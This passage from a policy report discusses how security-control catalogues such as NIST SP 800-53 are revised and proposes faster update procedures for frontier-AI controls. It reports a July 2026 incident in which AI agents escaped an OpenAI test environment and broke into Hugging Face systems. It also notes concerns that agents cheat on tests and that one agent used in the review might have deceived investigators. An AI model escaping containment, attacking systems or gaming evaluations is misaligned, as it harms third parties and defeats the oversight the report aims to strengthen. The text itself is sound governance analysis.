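AI companies already have a restricted channel in the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols in confidence. That material would be very useful in an annex. But if the annex were available only through the Forum, a small developer would have to meet the public pass mark without seeing the attacks its larger rivals had practised on. Access should depend on whether an organisation needs the material and can protect it, not on whether it belongs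 to an industry body.

Restricted annexes can also hide weak tests. For each restriction, the author should have to give a written reason, let an independent reviewer see the material, and publish it after a fixed period, such as a year, unless the reviewer agrees that it is still dangerous. Some restricted material will leak, since every developer and assessor with access adds to the risk. Any control that a leak would make worthless therefore needs a backup.

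### SP 800-53 from 2005 to 2025

NIST revised SP 800-53 often in its early years and then much more slowly. The table leaves out updates that only corrected errors.

| Edition | Published | Months since the previous one | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edition | February 2005 | – | Recommended controls for federal systems |
| Revision 1 | December 2006 | 22 | Smaller updates |
| Revision 2 | December 2007 | 12 | Advice on industrial control systems |
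| Revision 3 | August 2009 | 20 | Common controls for civilian and national security systems; more on advanced attackers |
| Revision 4 | April 2013 | 44 | More on insiders, supply chains and mobile devices |
| Revision 5 | September 2020 | 89 | Privacy and security controls in one catalogue; a new supply chain family; baselines in a separate volume |
| Release 5.1.1 | November 2023 | 38 | One control and three enhancements on log-in systems and the keys behind them |
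| Release 5.2.0 | August 2025 | 21 | One control and two enhancements on software resilience and updates |

The first two revisions were modest. *Recommended Security Controls for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Ross, 2009) describes Revision 3 as the first major update since 2005.

NIST published a first draft of Revision 5 in August 2017 and a final draft 31 months later, in March 2020. It gave the public 74 days to comment on the final draft and finished in September 2020. A shorter comment period would have saved a few weeks at most, so public consultation was not the main reason the revision took so long.

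NIST now accepts suggestions all year. NIST's *SP 800-53 Public Comment Site* describes four stages:

1. **Proposal:** anyone suggests a new control or a change to an old one.
2. **Candidate:** NIST edits the suggestions it likes and opens them for comment, usually for 30 to 90 days.
3. **Awaiting release:** NIST settles the comments and shows users what is coming, so that they can prepare.
4. **Release:** the change enters the catalogue.

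A submitted proposal may not reach the second stage. NIST's *Draft SP 800-53 Controls on Secure and Reliable Patches Available for Comment* (2025) explains that NIST sends out only new or changed controls, so commenters have less to read than they once did. A hospital with one security specialist can comment on three controls, but probably not on a thousand.

NIST's stated policy is to make up to two minor releases a year and a major one every two years. Its *SP 800-53 Comment Site FAQ* still listed the two-year cycle in July 2026, nearly six years after Revision 5, with no sign of Revision 6. NIST also defines a minor release as one that corrects errors without adding technical requirements, yet both recent releases added controls. In practice, NIST has replaced its major revisions with small, urgent ones. This is a better system than its stated policy, but users cannot plan around it.

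### An urgent control in 2023

NIST can update its catalogue quickly, as Release 5.1.1 shows. In 2023, suspected Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to get into the email accounts of the Commerce Secretary and other officials. NIST's Victoria Yan Pillitteri told Federal News Network that "the time to act is now" and that the broader problem was a gap in NIST's catalogue.

NIST opened a draft for comment on 17 October, closed comments on 31 October and published the final version on 7 November. Two weeks was long enough for the text to change, from two enhancements in the draft to three in the final version. NIST published it about 17 weeks after Microsoft disclosed the breach in July.

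NIST could move this quickly partly because no one had to adopt the new control. It left the control out of every baseline, and NIST (2023) told organisations that they could put off the changes until Release 6.0.0, which had no date, so agencies had no deadline for adopting the control.

Release 5.2.0 followed the same pattern with a firmer timetable. An executive order in June 2025 set a deadline of 2 September, and Biometric Update's *NIST revision of SP 800-53 highlights rising stakes in patch, update security* reported that NIST finished just before it. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) lists changes to controls and their explanations, but the baselines, which set the minimum that people must meet, did not change. It is evidently much easier to add something to the catalogue than to the baselines.

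### Other revision cycles, and the pace of AI

ISO/IEC 27001 has had editions in 2005, 2013 and 2022. Under its rules, ISO reviews every standard at least once every five years, and national bodies vote to confirm, revise or withdraw it. A vote to confirm leaves the text unchanged, so eight or nine years can pass between editions. ISO can also amend a standard between editions.

CIS updates the CIS Controls on no fixed cycle. It published version 7 in March 2018, 7.1 in April 2019, 8 in May 2021 and 8.1 in June 2024, at intervals of 13, 25 and 37 months. CIS can publish sooner than ISO because it does not need votes from dozens of countries, but a private author evidently also slows down as its catalogue matures.

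Frontier models change much faster than NIST's catalogue. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and was testing GPT-5.6 Sol by July 2026. Revision 5 of SP 800-53, still the current revision, came out two years before ChatGPT. A gap of 21 months between releases is too long to keep up with frontier models, although Pillitteri said in 2025 that the new process would help NIST issue standards "at the pace of technology".

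Many controls do not need frequent updates. AC-6's core requirement, least privilege, still applies because people with too much access cause the same problems on any computer. If the tests and thresholds were in technical annexes, the catalogue's owner could update the main text once a year and the annexes every three months, with a separate procedure for emergencies.

### How a lesson from July 2026 would become a control

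In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment during an evaluation and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The escape began around 9 July and the attack on 11 July, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI found evidence of the escape on 18 or 19 July and announced its models' role on 21 July.

One lesson is that developers should notice an escape sooner. The attack came about two days after the escape, so a developer that noticed within a few hours could probably have prevented the break-in. A new control might read: "The developer detects any agent acting outside its test environment within one hour, and stops it within 15 minutes of detection." The wording and numbers are the author's own.

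Before the catalogue can be updated after an incident, someone has to tell its author what happened. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns against confusing incident reporting with information sharing and incident response. In a presentation, the Forum defines reporting as a formal, typically one-way notice to a government authority. A regulator could therefore receive a good report that never reaches the people who write the controls.

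Covino and colleagues think the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York, so the law might not have required a report at all. Even when a report is required, they think those states ask for little more than a summary. The catalogue's author would therefore need its own reporting agreement with developers, and that agreement should cover near misses. OpenAI has said that its teams saw signs of agents breaking out of test environments as early as May, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

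The author can draft a time limit for detection almost at once, because it depends on little more than the dates of the escape and the discovery. A control that addresses the causes takes longer. OpenAI's technical report and two outside analyses came out in late August. The outside researchers had spent six days on OpenAI's premises, with more than 70,000 messages and files to review. They relied heavily on AI agents for the review, including one that had taken part in the attack. They do not believe that it deceived them, but they could not confirm this.

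The causes may also call for a different kind of control. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the researchers, told Axios that securing test environments is a "losing battle" on its own, since agents will be much more capable in six months and may be just as determined to cheat. Cotra wants minimum standards that remove models' motivation to cheat on tests, but nobody knows how to write such standards in a form an assessor can check. The catalogue's author could publish the limit on detection time as a control and list motivation as a research problem, making clear that the limit doesn't solve it.

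During review, other developers would ask whether one hour is realistic, and for which tests. A company that runs thousands of agents might get hundreds of false alarms a day. Independent testers would want the same control to apply to their environments, or to know why it did not. Two weeks would be enough for comments on a single control, as it was in 2023.

**Publication and adoption.** The estimates below start from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July 2026. The emergency procedure is the author's own suggestion.

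| Process | When the control would appear | When anyone would have to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, at its 2023 speed | Mid-November 2026 | No date, if NIST again left it out of the baselines |
| NIST's two-year cycle, if a round began in May 2027 | November 2027 | About November 2028, if agencies had a year |
| ISO, at its normal 18 to 36 months | January 2028 to July 2029 | Up to three years later, if certified companies got as long as they did for ISO/IEC 27001 |
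| A catalogue updated as often as the CIS Controls | August 2027 to August 2029 | When a customer, insurer or regulator asked for it |
| Emergency procedure: two weeks to publish, 30 days to comply | Early August 2026 | Early September 2026 |

The row for the CIS Controls assumes that the lesson arrives just after a release and can't be added until the next one. Such unlucky timing does happen. The Cloud Security Alliance, for example, last updated its AI Controls Matrix in the same month as the break-in. The ISO estimate is too short because it leaves out the time needed to agree to start the work.

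The US government responded faster than most of these processes would. NIST, the NSA and CISA published their practices on agent incidents in October, about three months after OpenAI's announcement. But whoever writes a catalogue would still have to add the time limits.

An earlier report from OpenAI would have helped more than faster drafting of a control. If OpenAI had reported the signs it saw in May, NIST's 2023 process would have produced a control in late August at the earliest, after the attack. The emergency procedure could have produced one by mid-June, but it would have helped only if OpenAI had followed it.

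### Emergency changes

Companies could easily abuse a two-week procedure to push through an exemption before critics noticed, so emergency changes should normally only add a control or make one stricter. But the author should be able to immediately suspend a control that turns out to be dangerous in itself, such as a required monitoring tool with a serious flaw.

The public should be able to comment on an emergency control after it is issued. The control could expire after six months unless the author confirms it through the ordinary process, with public comments and a record of what it cost. Some emergency controls will deserve to expire. For example, a one-hour limit chosen in the two weeks after a frightening incident may prove too long for a hacking test and needlessly strict for an agent that can only edit spreadsheets.

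Somebody also has to be able to declare an emergency. If only the developers can, they may prefer to wait. If the catalogue's author and a government testing body could each declare one on its own, neither could delay the response to a serious report by failing to act.

### Version numbers and failed controls

Frequent changes make it harder to know what a company has promised. A developer that reports compliance with "the catalogue" could mean last month's text or one from three years ago. Each assessment should therefore state which version of the main text and of each annex the assessor used.

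Keeping control numbers the same across versions helps prevent confusion. Version 7 of the CIS Controls used number 4 for administrator privileges, but version 8 uses it for secure settings, so a contract that mentions only "CIS Control 4" is ambiguous. NIST avoids this by never reusing a number, but in 2023 it added leading zeros to its labels, so AC-6 became AC-06. People will hardly notice the change, but a program that searches for the old label may find nothing.

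When NIST withdraws a control, it either drops the content or moves it into another control. That works for duplicates and outdated technology, but a failed safety control is more urgent because companies may be relying on it. If researchers find a trick that defeats every filter of a certain type, the author should mark the control as failed the same day, tell developers in confidence how the trick works, and name a substitute if there is one. The old entry should stay visible with the reason for its failure, or another company may reinvent it.

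When a test stops working, some of its past results may also be unreliable. If test questions leaked in March, a pass from April is meaningless, though one from January may still count. Assessors need to include the date of each test in their reports so that readers can tell which results to discard.

### Companies assessed against an older version

Every new version leaves some companies assessed against the previous one. NIST said on its page for Revision 4, Ross's *Security and Privacy Controls for Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, that it would withdraw that edition one year after Revision 5 replaced it. FedRAMP did not publish its Revision 5 baselines until May 2023, 32 months after NIST finished the text. Cloud companies therefore kept preparing for assessments against Revision 4 after NIST had withdrawn it.

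The payment card industry plans these changes better. It published version 4.0 of its security standard in March 2022, accepted the old version until March 2024, and made many of the new requirements compulsory only in March 2025. Shops knew all three dates in advance. But three years is far too long for a control against an attack that already works on current models.

A frontier AI catalogue could set a separate deadline for each control. A developer might get 30 days to shorten its detection time, six months to train staff in a new procedure, and two years to rebuild a data centre. If an annual release changed ten of a baseline's 200 controls, the assessor would check new evidence for those ten and for a sample of the rest, to confirm that the company still met them. NIST already publishes SP 800-53 in machine-readable formats, so a company can find the differences between releases automatically.

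Laws are the slowest to catch up with new editions. A US nuclear safety rule still refers to the 2001 edition of a fire protection standard that has had at least four newer editions. A legislature that names a fixed version of the catalogue gives companies certainty, but its law will soon require outdated controls. If it names "the current version", the editors can change companies' legal duties without a vote by the legislature, and courts may object, especially if the editors work for a private body.

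California's approach avoids part of this problem. A developer could promise in its own safety framework to meet a named version of the catalogue, and to either adopt each later version within a stated number of days or publish its reasons for refusing. The legislature would then not need to amend the law whenever someone found a new way past a filter.
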